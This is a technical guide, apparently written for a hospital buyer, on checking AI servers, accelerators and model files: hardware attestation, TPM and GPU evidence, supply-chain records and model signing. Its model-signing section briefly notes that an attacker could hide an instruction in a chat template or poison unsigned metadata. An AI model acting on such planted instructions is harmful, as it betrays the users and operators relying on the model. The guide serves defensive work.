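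A legitimate update also changes the key. If the hospital kept a list of approved layer-3 keys, its own network cards would fail the check after every security patch. It should instead record the key that comes from S₀ and check the layers below it by their digests. A changed key would also make existing encrypted data unreadable, so Google's profile derives a second secret for encryption that leaves out the code digest. This secret stays the same unless the signing authority, the mode or one of a few other stable inputs changes.

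DICE measures code before it runs. If an attacker exploits a bug in the loader while it is running, S₁ is still correct because the stored code hasn't changed. The attacker can then use S₁ to compute B and C and impersonate a card with approved firmware. This is a reason to keep the first layer small. The Trusted Computing Group also notes that changes to DICE itself don't show up in S₁. Some manufacturers can update their DICE code after sale, so their customers have to trust that update process.

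### Records from factory to rack

A device key identifies one chip, so the hospital needs other signed records to check whether the whole server is the one that left the factory and where its firmware came from.

| Record | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | The public key of one chip or device | The chip maker or server maker |
| Platform certificate | The server's maker, model, serial number and components, tied to its TPM or another root of trust | Usually the server maker |
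| Delta platform certificate | Hardware changes after the server left the factory | The reseller, integrator or owner that made them |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | The components and libraries inside a piece of firmware or software | Its supplier |
| Reference integrity manifest (RIM) | The measurements that approved firmware should produce | The firmware's supplier |
| Build provenance | The source, build process and build system behind a file, with the file's digest | The build system, or whoever carried out each step |

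According to the Trusted Computing Group, the component list in a platform certificate can serve as a hardware bill of materials, with serial numbers and network addresses. The group released version 2.1 of the certificate format in January 2026. The hospital should confirm that its checking tool can read the version its supplier uses.

When someone discovers a flaw in a common library, the hospital can search the SBOMs for that library instead of asking each supplier whether its firmware contains it. An SBOM doesn't show who compiled the firmware or whether the compiled file came from the listed parts.

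Build provenance is a record of how software was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how far a buyer can rely on that record. At build level 1, provenance exists but may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so an engineer who can edit a build script can't also forge the record of what the script did.

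The in-toto framework can cover every step from source code to release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. If someone swaps a management controller's firmware between compiling and release signing, the digest recorded as the compiler's output won't match the one recorded as the input to signing. The records would still match if the attacker had made the change in the source code beforehand.

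The hospital can use these records to check a running machine only if it can connect them to the machine's measurements. The digest of a firmware file may differ from what a TPM records when that firmware runs, and a RIM supplies the expected measurement. In 2024, however, the NSA found that few hardware and software vendors gave customers RIMs or SBOMs. NVIDIA has since begun publishing some reference values. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and a switch chip.

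### Checking the 200 servers

The hospital has to prepare for the check when it places the order. A TPM is typically an optional extra on servers, and some makers also treat the platform certificate as one, according to NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023). If a reseller adds memory or drives, the hospital also needs a delta certificate from the reseller.

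Boyens and colleagues, in a guide that NIST published as Special Publication 1800-34, built and tested a delivery check with several manufacturers. Adapted to the hospital's order, it could run like this:

1. Before delivery, the hospital obtains the serial numbers of the 200 servers and 1,600 accelerators, along with the root certificates, directly from the manufacturers.
2. Staff connect each server to a quarantine network and start it from a trusted checking image, not from the operating system on its disks.
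3. The checking program verifies the platform certificate up to the manufacturer's root, then sends a challenge to confirm that this machine holds the matching private key.
4. It compares the serial number in the certificate with the order, and a member of staff compares it with the label on the case. A server can be genuine and still be the wrong one.
5. It compares the certificate's component list with the parts it finds.
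6. It checks the certificate of each accelerator, sends each one a challenge, and looks for any key or serial number that appears twice among the 1,600.
7. It records the first firmware measurements and compares them with the suppliers' reference values, where these exist, and with the other 199 servers.
8. If everything matches, the server's keys, parts and measurements go into the hospital's asset register. Otherwise, the server stays in quarantine.

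Dell's tool, which needs no network connection, shows how steps 3 and 5 work in practice. It reads a certificate stored in the server's management controller, checks the signature and certificate chain, and challenges the controller to prove that it holds the private key. If any check fails, the tool stops. Otherwise, it compares the current parts with the factory list and logs every mismatch.

The accelerator check in step 6 goes beyond what Boyens and colleagues tested. They worked with laptops, three servers and a set of hard drives, but no accelerators, and the list of parts that Intel's tool scans doesn't include them either. The hospital should ask whether its platform certificates cover the accelerators, which probably account for much of the servers' price.

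A key is better proof of a component's identity than the text most components report, since a counterfeit memory module could report a copied serial number. In the NIST project, Seagate's hard drives had their own keys and certificates. The server sent each drive a challenge, checked the signed reply, and then asked for signed digests of the drive's firmware. The team compared those digests with reference values it had received directly.

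The project also tested mismatches that the tools should catch. Intel's tool rejected a component file from a different machine and, later, the wrong platform certificate. The monitoring system detected a change to a virtual machine's hardware. These are good tests of the matching logic, but nobody was trying to fool it, and the guide states that the work was not a red-team exercise. Some of the software was a proof of concept. Firmware checks against signed reference manifests were still only planned, so the project used Eclypsium's scanner to look for unexpected or outdated firmware.

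Step 7 is weakest where no reference values exist. If one of the 200 servers reports a different digest from the rest for its management controller's firmware, the hospital knows which machine to investigate. But even if all the digests match, someone may have altered the firmware on every server before delivery, in which case the hospital would record the altered version as its baseline.

The NSA advises treating servers that fail as defective and returning them, which the purchase contract has to allow. Some failures have harmless causes, such as a missing intermediate certificate or a reseller's undocumented memory upgrade. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly reject AI hardware worth millions, so the hospital should look for such causes before it sends anything back. The NSA accepts checking a random sample of servers until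 the process is fully automated. But a sample is a poor defense against a targeted attack, because it would probably miss a single altered server.

### What a genuine certificate can miss

An attacker who intercepts a server could solder an extra chip to its board. The checking program would still pass the server, because it would find every component on its list with the original key, and the extra chip doesn't have to identify itself. To look for additions, the hospital could open a few servers and compare the boards with photographs from the manufacturer, though even a careful inspection might miss a small part or a change inside a chip.

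The certificates also depend on the honesty of the factory's staff. If an insider fits a malicious network card before the factory makes its component list, the list will include the card and the platform certificate will be valid. An insider might also be able to certify a key that exists outside any chip. Buying from several manufacturers limits how many servers one compromised factory can affect, but it gives the hospital more tools and root certificates to maintain.

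### Repair, resale and disposal

Replacing a broken part makes the server differ from its platform certificate, so the next check fails. Boyens and colleagues describe several ways to fix this. The owner can sign a delta certificate that records the change. With Intel's system, an administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel regenerates the records. Dell's technicians use special tools to create a new component list, which Dell then signs.

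Delta certificates let the hospital make repairs without waiting for the manufacturer. Anyone can issue one, though, and the verifier's policy sets which issuers it trusts. If that policy is too loose, a thief who swaps an accelerator could also issue a certificate for the replacement. The hospital should accept delta certificates only if they are signed with named keys, and should match each one to a repair order. If 2% of its accelerators fail each year, it will have 32 replacements to document annually.

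A replacement accelerator has its own key. The hospital should add that key to the register and remove the old one, because the faulty accelerator may be repaired and sold, and its certificate will still be genuine. Replacing a motherboard may also replace the TPM, in which case the hospital should repeat the whole delivery check on the server.

When the hospital sells a server, it also has to remove the server from its own list of accepted devices, because the manufacturer's certificate usually remains valid. Clearing the TPM makes the storage keys the hospital created unusable but leaves the endorsement key in place for the next owner.

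Newer designs separate the manufacturer's identity from the owner's. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* defines one identity for the chip's creator and another for its owner. Google's profile has a hidden input to the key calculation that can change when the device is sold, which gives the new owner different keys. According to the CHIPS Alliance, which maintains Caliptra, the design has fuses for a 512-bit device secret and for 256 bits of "field entropy", which is randomness that an owner can add after delivery. Someone who copied the factory secret can't compute the keys that depend on the added value without knowing that value too.

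Before scrapping a server, the hospital may want to destroy the device secret itself. If the secret is in fuses and the maker has left them writable, burning every remaining bit to 1 replaces it with a value that everyone knows. Otherwise, the hospital has to destroy the chip physically. Destroying the secret also makes any data encrypted under it unreadable, including stored model weights, unless a backup of the decryption key exists elsewhere.

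## Getting signed evidence of the firmware on servers and accelerators

Once the 200 servers have passed their delivery checks, the hospital can use the same hardware keys to find out what firmware each machine has started. The host's TPM holds a record, and each of the eight accelerators can sign its own report, so the verifier has to collect nine pieces of evidence per server and establish that they all describe the same machine.

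### How a TPM records a start-up

A TPM keeps start-up measurements in a small set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which follows this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ new digest)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. With SHA-256, the TPM joins two 32-byte values, hashes the 64 bytes and keeps the 32-byte result, so the register stays the same size however many components the server measures.

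In a toy version with two-digit numbers, extending the register means multiplying its old value by 7, adding the new digest and keeping the last two digits. The host firmware has the digest 12, the operating system loader 47 and the kernel 85. A malicious loader has the digest 60.

| | Approved start-up | Loader and kernel swapped | Malicious loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| After component 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
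| After component 2 | 31 | 69 | 44 |
| After component 3 | 02 | 30 | 93 |

The swapped start-up has the same three digests but ends at 30 instead of 02 because each step scrambles everything recorded before it. A plain sum would be 144 for both orders. Order matters for security because a program that runs earlier can change what runs later.

The malicious loader can't remove its own digest, 60, from the record. The host firmware measures the loader before running it, so the register already holds 44 when the loader starts, and the loader can only add more digests. In the toy version, it could bring the register back to 31 by adding a made-up digest of 23, since 7 × 44 + 23 = 331. With SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find such a value. Restarting the server clears the register, but the firmware then measures the loader again.

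The loader can still record false measurements for later components. For example, it could start an altered kernel and record 85 for it. The final value would still be wrong because of the 60, but the verifier shouldn't trust any entry after the first unexpected one. If an attacker controls the root of trust that makes the first measurement, every entry could be false.

A final value of 93 doesn't show which component changed, so the server also keeps a log of each component and its digest. The log is in ordinary memory, where an attacker can edit it, so the verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register value that the TPM signed. If the attacker changes the 60 in the log to 47, the calculation gives 02, but the signed value is still 93.

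### One attestation exchange

A check of server 112 could run as follows:

1. The hospital's verifier generates a nonce, for example 32 random bytes, and sends it to the server.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with its register values. The server returns the signed values, the log and the certificates.
3. The verifier checks the TPM's signature and certificate chain.
4. It asks the certificate issuers whether they have revoked any certificate in the chain. The usual method is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The possible answers are "good", "revoked" and "unknown", and each one comes with a period of validity, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.
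5. It confirms that the signed nonce is the one it sent, and that the reply arrived within the time limit.
6. It recalculates the registers from the log and compares each digest with the reference values.
7. It applies the hospital's policy and passes the result to the patient-record system.

Matching the reference values shows that the supplier released this firmware, but the hospital's policy sets whether to accept it. The policy might reject a genuine release older than the hospital's minimum version, or a server with Secure Boot switched off. It also needs a rule for an "unknown" revocation answer and for an OCSP service that doesn't respond.

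### The accelerator's signed report

The TPM's record covers the host's start-up but generally not the firmware running inside the accelerators, so the verifier also needs evidence from each accelerator. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard, defines the messages that one component (the requester) uses to request certificates and signed measurements from another (the responder). The two can also use SPDM to set up an encrypted session.

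On an NVIDIA H100, the requester is part of the host's driver and the responder runs on the GPU's managing processor. Gu and colleagues traced the exchange by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools.

The verifier starts with a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The driver's three include NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier replaces with its own copy because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The verifier then checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

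Next, it requests the report, which the GPU signs with an attestation key. The GPU derives this key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware, much as DICE does. Each report has 64 measurement records, so a full check of the hospital's 1,600 accelerators covers 102,400 records. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.

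NVIDIA says the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the VBIOS, the hardware's state after initialization, some settings that can change during operation, and microcode that the driver loads.

The GPU's VBIOS is stored on the board, and the host's driver loads more firmware each time the GPU starts. An administrator can update the driver without changing the VBIOS, so NVIDIA publishes a separate reference file for each. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the example of driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01, which have one signed file each. Both files list expected SHA-384 digests by position. The verifier uses the version numbers in the report to fetch the right pair of files, checks their signatures and compares the active entries with the GPU's records. It also confirms that the two files don't both have an active entry for the same position.

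The verifier fetches the reference files for whatever versions the GPU reports, so an old release can pass as long as its file is available and the file's certificate is still valid. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's online service also accepted pre-release drivers, whose reference files have certificates marked as on hold. Customers now have to opt in to accepting them, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

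In confidential-computing mode, a GPU that has passed attestation still won't accept work until the user or the customer's control software sets it to "ready". The hospital can have its start-up script wait for the verifier's approval before setting this state with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. But anyone who can run that command can skip the wait, so the ready state doesn't prove that the GPU was checked.

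### Reading the result

The customer doesn't have to do the comparison. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) accepts a GPU's report over the internet, checks it and returns a signed token. NVIDIA runs the service in an attested enclave, an isolated environment that can itself produce evidence. The token consists of claims, which are named results that a program can test. These are the most useful ones for the hospital, with the meanings that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives them:

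| Claim | Meaning | What the hospital should require |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether attestation succeeded overall | `true` |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference files | `success` |
| `eat_nonce` | The nonce used in the exchange | The value that the hospital sent |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Whether the GPU's certificates are valid, expired or revoked | `valid`, with OCSP status `good` |
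| `secboot` | Whether the GPU's secure boot is on | `true` |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debug facilities are on | `disabled` |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` and `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | Installed versions | Versions on the hospital's approved list |
| `ueid` | The GPU's unique identifier | One of the eight registered for this server |

The hospital needs to check more than the overall result, because NVIDIA doesn't know which versions the hospital has approved or which GPUs belong in server 112. The hospital also needs to compare the nonce in the report with the one it sent. Another claim, `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match`, is true if the nonce in the report matches the one given to the GPU. If software on the server chose that nonce, the claim could be true even though the hospital never sent it.

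### The driver that nobody measured

The phrase "driver measurement" is misleading. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and the GPU still passed attestation. NVIDIA replied that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that its attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

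This is a serious gap if the hospital checks only the GPU evidence. The kernel driver handles the weights on their way to the accelerator and holds the keys for the encrypted session. A malicious driver can't forge the GPU's signature, but it can pass on a genuine report and then alter the weights.

The host's evidence has to cover the driver, and the developer suggested two Linux features for this. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record a file's digest before Linux uses the file. With dm-verity, Linux checks each block of a disk image against a tree of digests as it reads the block. If the driver is in such an image and the measured start-up includes the digest at the top of the tree, changing the driver either changes the host's measurements or makes the read fail. The hospital should test this on one server by loading a driver with a harmless change and confirming that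 the verifier rejects the machine.

### Joining the host's evidence to the accelerators'

Intel Trust Authority, an online verification service, can check both kinds of evidence in one request. Intel (2026) describes the process for a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs. A client program collects the virtual machine's evidence and the GPUs' reports and sends them to Intel. Intel verifies the processor's part, forwards the rest to NVIDIA's service, and then returns a single signed token with both results. One request can cover eight GPUs, so the hospital would need one request per server.

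The combined check fails if either service fails. When NVIDIA's service is slow or down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and the nonce may expire before the client can try again. Intel also offers a local component that checks the GPU evidence without calling NVIDIA's attestation service, although it still needs NVIDIA's reference files and revocation responses.

A single token doesn't prove that all its evidence came from one machine. Intel's design allows the GPU to be in a different server from the virtual machine, as long as the GPU's driver runs on the GPU's server. The hospital should therefore compare each GPU's identifier with the eight it registered for that server. It also needs to know that the approved virtual machine is using those GPUs, not just forwarding their reports. The measured driver gives some assurance of this, because it sets up the encrypted session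 with the GPU that will do the work.

If the hospital doesn't use confidential virtual machines, it can tie the GPU reports to the server's TPM with a second nonce. The verifier sends a random number N, and the server collects a report containing N from each of its eight GPUs, R₁ to R₈. It then computes

N′ = H(N ‖ R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ R₈)

and asks the TPM to sign N′ together with its register values. The verifier repeats the calculation from the reports it receives. If someone replaces one of the eight reports afterward, N′ no longer matches. The TPM's signature shows that these reports were on this server, and the register values show what software the server had started. The verifier still has to trust that software to have collected the reports from the server's own GPUs.

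In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system as an open problem, because an attacker might relay evidence from another device or substitute one device for another. The problem grows with the size of the system, and they gave the example of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, in which dozens of GPUs, processors and switches have to count as one machine. They also reported inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

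### Management controllers, switches and network cards

The management controller needs separate evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording an approved server configuration. It lists a validation report from the server maker or integrator as the evidence for the server's BIOS and management-controller firmware. That report describes the configuration they tested, so to learn what the controller in server 112 is running now, the hospital needs a signed measurement from a root of trust that protects the controller.

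In NVIDIA's switch trays, the management controller sends SPDM requests to the tray's five roots of trust, and each returns measurements of itself and of the component it protects. The controller relays the messages, but it can't alter a signed reply without invalidating the signature.

According to NVIDIA, the reference values come in three sets, one for each update package. The controller's package also contains firmware for the tray's programmable chip. If an administrator updates only the controller, the combination of controller and chip firmware may match no published set, even though both are genuine. A check during an update can also fail because the tray's two switch chips briefly run different versions.

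Some measurements, such as those specific to one device, have no reference value, and NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore them. This avoids false alarms from values like serial numbers, which differ on every tray. The hospital should still keep a list of what its verifier ignores, because a change in one of those values won't make verification fail.

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the reference files that NVIDIA publishes for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 network cards. An IETF wiki page describes the contents of the file for one ConnectX-7 firmware version. The file contains five expected values. Four are SHA-512 digests, and the fifth is a four-byte number that NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 documentation doesn't explain. The part of the file that should identify the device names only the vendor, so a verifier has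 to work out the product from the file's own identifier. This makes it harder to write one program for cards from several makers.

Even with all these sources, the hospital probably won't have signed evidence for every one of the 21 firmware items on a server like the DGX B300. The approved list would be more useful if it showed whether each item has a signed measurement, a version number that software on the server displays, or no evidence.

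### Which NVIDIA hardware supports this

In late 2025, NVIDIA offered GPU attestation only on confidential-computing systems and not on Jetson modules. It has since dropped the confidential-computing requirement for newer data-centre GPUs. A library called Corelib collects signed evidence outside confidential-computing mode by communicating with the GPU's firmware over SPDM. NVIDIA lists Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, as the only architecture Corelib supports.

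NVIDIA has also released Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that checks GPU firmware daily or on demand. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. It can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin.

| Hardware | Confidential-computing mode | Attestation through Corelib or Fleet Intelligence |
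|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes, with one GPU or all eight | No |
| B200 | Yes, with one or several GPUs | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes, with one GPU | Blackwell is supported; confirm for this card |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes, through Fleet Intelligence |
| DGX Spark (GB10) | No | Not listed by name |
| Jetson Orin | No | No; its GPU is older than Blackwell |
| Jetson Thor | Not listed | Not listed by name, although its GPU is a Blackwell |

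Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200, assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine. Attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between the GPUs in this mode to make it faster. The mode requires driver release 570 or later, firmware 1.7.0 or later, and an AMD or Intel processor that supports confidential virtual machines. The hospital can't use this mode on only half of a server. For confidential containers, which run packaged applications inside confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine.

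Hospitals with Blackwell servers can now get signed firmware evidence without changing how they run their software. But that evidence is less useful outside confidential mode, because an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's memory and many of its control registers. Someone could therefore edit the model weights in that memory even if the GPU's firmware is genuine.

Gu and colleagues measured part of this difference by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host, four bytes at a time. Outside confidential mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did. They couldn't tell what most of the remaining registers do and called on NVIDIA to explain why those registers need to stay readable.

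An integrator building a medical device around a Jetson Orin can't use any of these GPU reports. It could add a TPM and attest the start-up software instead. For a Thor, it should ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing whether Corelib works on that module, since a shared architecture doesn't guarantee support. The DGX Spark, for example, has a Blackwell GPU, but NVIDIA doesn't support confidential computing on it, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

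### Accelerators from AMD, Intel, Google and AWS

Accelerators from other makers may not offer the same evidence. AMD and Intel both make processors that can attest a confidential virtual machine, but that attestation doesn't measure the firmware of an AMD or Intel accelerator in the same server. Intel's June 2026 guide to GPU attestation lists only NVIDIA accelerators as supported.

Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) design their own accelerators, and most customers rent them, so the chip's designer is usually also the cloud provider. Evidence about the rented virtual machine may be useful, but the customer should ask whether it covers the accelerator's firmware or only the host.

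With any of the four, the hospital can ask for a demonstration on the exact product it plans to use. The supplier should show that each accelerator has its own certified key and that it signs its firmware measurements together with a nonce chosen by the hospital. The supplier should also publish reference values and let the hospital check the report with its own program. If a supplier can show only a dashboard marked "verified", the hospital is relying on the supplier's word.

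### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers three ways to verify a GPU report. They differ in who compares the report with the reference values, but NVIDIA supplies those values in all three.

| Method | Who compares the measurements | What the site needs from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service (NRAS) | NVIDIA | A connection for every check |
| Local verifier | The customer | Reference files and revocation answers |
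| Trust Outpost | The customer | The same data, through a cache on the customer's premises |

The remote service is the simplest to run, but it gives NVIDIA the IP address and unique identity of each GPU the hospital checks. The hospital should register for an access key, because NVIDIA announced that from August 15, 2025, it would limit the rate of requests made without one. Without a key, if all 200 servers restarted after a power cut and requested attestation together, some might have to wait before serving patients.

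With local verification, the hospital makes the decision itself and can also compare a new report with the one it recorded at delivery. Local verification still depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and it usually needs a network connection too.

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether local attestation needs a network connection. *Integration Options* recommends local attestation for isolated networks and advertises "zero network dependencies after setup", but *Attestation using Local Verifier* includes NVIDIA's online reference and revocation services in the process. On a disconnected network, the local verifier can fail when its revocation request times out.

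The verifier can read reference files from a local disk, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, so staff can download them in advance for the versions the hospital has approved. Revocation answers are harder to store in advance because they expire. Trust Outpost stores both kinds of data on site, and NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for disconnected systems. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, and somebody has to bring in fresh data. If they do so once a week, a GPU could continue to pass for up to seven days after NVIDIA revokes its certificate, or longer if the stored answers remain valid.

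Licensing can also affect the choice. NVIDIA's (2026) product terms, last modified in September, require a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential-computing software but allow free development use. The terms define this software to include the attestation tools and services, so the hospital should ask whether its server price covers them.

The same terms help customers who rent servers. A provider that stores NVIDIA's attestation data and uses it to serve its own customers must publish how often it refreshes the data, tell those customers promptly about revocations, and must not prevent them from using NVIDIA's services directly. If the hospital rents from such a provider, it can therefore send a GPU's report directly to NVIDIA and compare the answer with the provider's.

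## Signing a model and checking it before loading

The hospital's 140 GB of weights arrive in a folder with several much smaller files, and a change to any of them can change the model's answers. The tokenizer file assigns a number to each piece of text. If someone swapped the numbers for "hyper" and "hypo", the model could receive "hypotension" in place of "hypertension" even though every weight was correct. The configuration file sets how the serving software runs the weights. A chat template wraps each request in fixed text, where an attacker could hide an instruction. Some models also come with their own program code.

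A signature on the weights alone doesn't protect the model's other files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because publishers often sign the weights or the packaged program but leave templates and metadata unsigned. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the server checks all of it when it runs the model.

If the publisher signs each file separately, users can mix signed files that don't belong together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. The publisher therefore needs to sign a manifest, a single list of all the files with the digest of each.

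### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a detached signature, which is a separate file stored beside the model. The publisher doesn't have to change the model files, so the same method works for any model format. The signature file has four layers, one inside another:

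| Layer, from the inside out | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Manifest | The path and digest of every file |
| in-toto statement | The manifest, in a standard structure that other tools can read |
| Signed envelope | The statement and the signature over it |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, plus the public key, certificates or log record needed to check the signature |

The second layer comes from in-toto, a framework that also records the steps of a software build. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a list of subjects, each with a name and a digest, and a "predicate", which holds any claims the signer makes about them. A publisher could later use the predicate for a model card or test results without needing a new format.

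The bundle contains the material for checking the signature, but an attacker can make a complete bundle too, so the hospital has to compare the key or identity in the bundle with one it already trusts.

### What happens when one byte changes

Suppose the hospital's model consists of four weight files of 35 GB each, a tokenizer and a configuration file. On server 112, someone changes one byte of the third weight file. The digests here are invented and shortened to four characters.

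| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on server 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Weights 2 | a940 | a940 |
| Weights 3 | 3bd2 | **e57f** |
| Weights 4 | 58c6 | 58c6 |
| Tokenizer | d10b | d10b |
| Configuration | 926a | 926a |

Five files match, but the model as a whole fails. The signature itself is still valid, because nobody has touched the manifest.

The attacker could edit the manifest so that it lists e57f. All six files would then match, but signature verification would fail because the signature covers the original manifest. If the attacker signed the edited manifest with their own key, the files would match and the signature would be valid, so only a check of the signer's identity would catch the change. The attacker could also delete the signature file, which would work if the server loads unsigned models.

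The hospital's checking program therefore has to know whose signature to expect. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tells users to check the signer's identity against their own policy before checking the signature and digests. It recommends doing this right after download and, ideally, again just before the server reads the model from disk into memory. Both checks cover the file, not the copy in the accelerator's memory.

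Red Hat tried the check on a small IBM model. After someone deleted the model's configuration file, verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". That message doesn't identify the missing file, so the hospital's staff would have to compare the digests themselves to find out what changed.

The manifest can also provide a short identifier for the whole model. The publisher joins the six digests, which take 192 bytes, and hashes them into one 32-byte root digest. The hospital can record this digest in its contract, asset register and list of approved models.

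### Choosing a signing key

The simplest option is for the publisher to create its own key pair and give out the public key. The hospital needs a trustworthy way to get that key, and the publisher needs a way to tell every customer if someone steals the private key.

A larger publisher can use certificates from its own or a commercial certificate authority, so that it can replace a signing key without sending every customer a new one. Certificates also work on a network with no internet connection. But the publisher still has to protect long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can sign malicious models. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of this risk.

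Sigstore, an open-source project with a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a model:

1. The publisher's training system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a login token.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and is valid just long enough to sign one model.
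3. The training system signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
4. The publisher distributes the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

The hospital can still check the signature years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry records when the model was signed. If someone at the company watches the log for unexpected entries, they can also catch an employee who secretly signs a model in the company's name.

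With Sigstore, the hospital trusts an account instead of a key, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can obtain a valid certificate. The public log can also be a drawback for an organization that doesn't want outsiders to know when it releases internal models. OMS supports private Sigstore services for such cases.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a "Signed" badge, and customers can check them with a free tool and NVIDIA's certificate. The instructions tell customers to download that certificate from the same catalog service as the model. An attacker who controlled the catalog could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, so the hospital should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel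 and keep its own copy.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. One of its examples is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on this version proves that the files came from NVIDIA, but it doesn't show what happened to them between Meta and NVIDIA.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but it calls the feature experimental and warns that future changes may break existing tools. The hospital would need to test its checking program after each update before using it to decide whether a server can start.

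There is less evidence about unsigned models. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes whole-bundle signing as "rarely applied in open model hubs", the public sites where developers share models, but this describes common practice and is not a count. A buyer should assume that a model from such a site is unsigned until they have found and checked a signature file.

### The time it takes to hash 140 GB

Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but the server first has to hash every file. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured the time this adds for 140 GB of data, the size of the hospital's model. The download took 2,220 seconds (37 minutes). Computing SHA-256 digests during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the files in a separate pass afterward raised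 the total by 53%, to 3,407 seconds.

The extra 20 minutes came from reading the data again from a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. A faster disk would shorten the second pass, until the processor became the bottleneck. These are the times for 140 GB at several speeds:

| Speed | Source of the figure | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 GB/s | Measured: separate pass on the slow disk | 20 minutes |
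| 0.33 GB/s | Measured: slowest processor result for an 8.6 GB model | 7 minutes |
| 1.4–2.8 GB/s | Intel Labs' estimate for processors | 50–101 seconds |
| 32 GB/s | Intel Labs' figure for the link from host memory to an accelerator | 4.4 seconds |
| 3,000 GB/s | Intel Labs' figure for memory in high-end accelerators | 0.05 seconds |

The last two rows are speeds for moving data, not measured hashing speeds.

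Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so it can't use an accelerator's thousands of parallel units. A hash tree can, because it splits the file into blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the hospital's weights would have about 17 million blocks, and an accelerator could hash many of them at once. If one block changed, the program would need to recompute only that block's hash and one digest at each of the 25 levels above it.

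Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built and timed such a system in *Sentry*. On an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, their SHA-256 tree was 1.1 to 30 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. On an A100 data-centre GPU, the best result was 52 times as fast. Their most memory-efficient method needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for the largest model they tested, but that model was 8.6 GB, about one-sixteenth the size of the hospital's.

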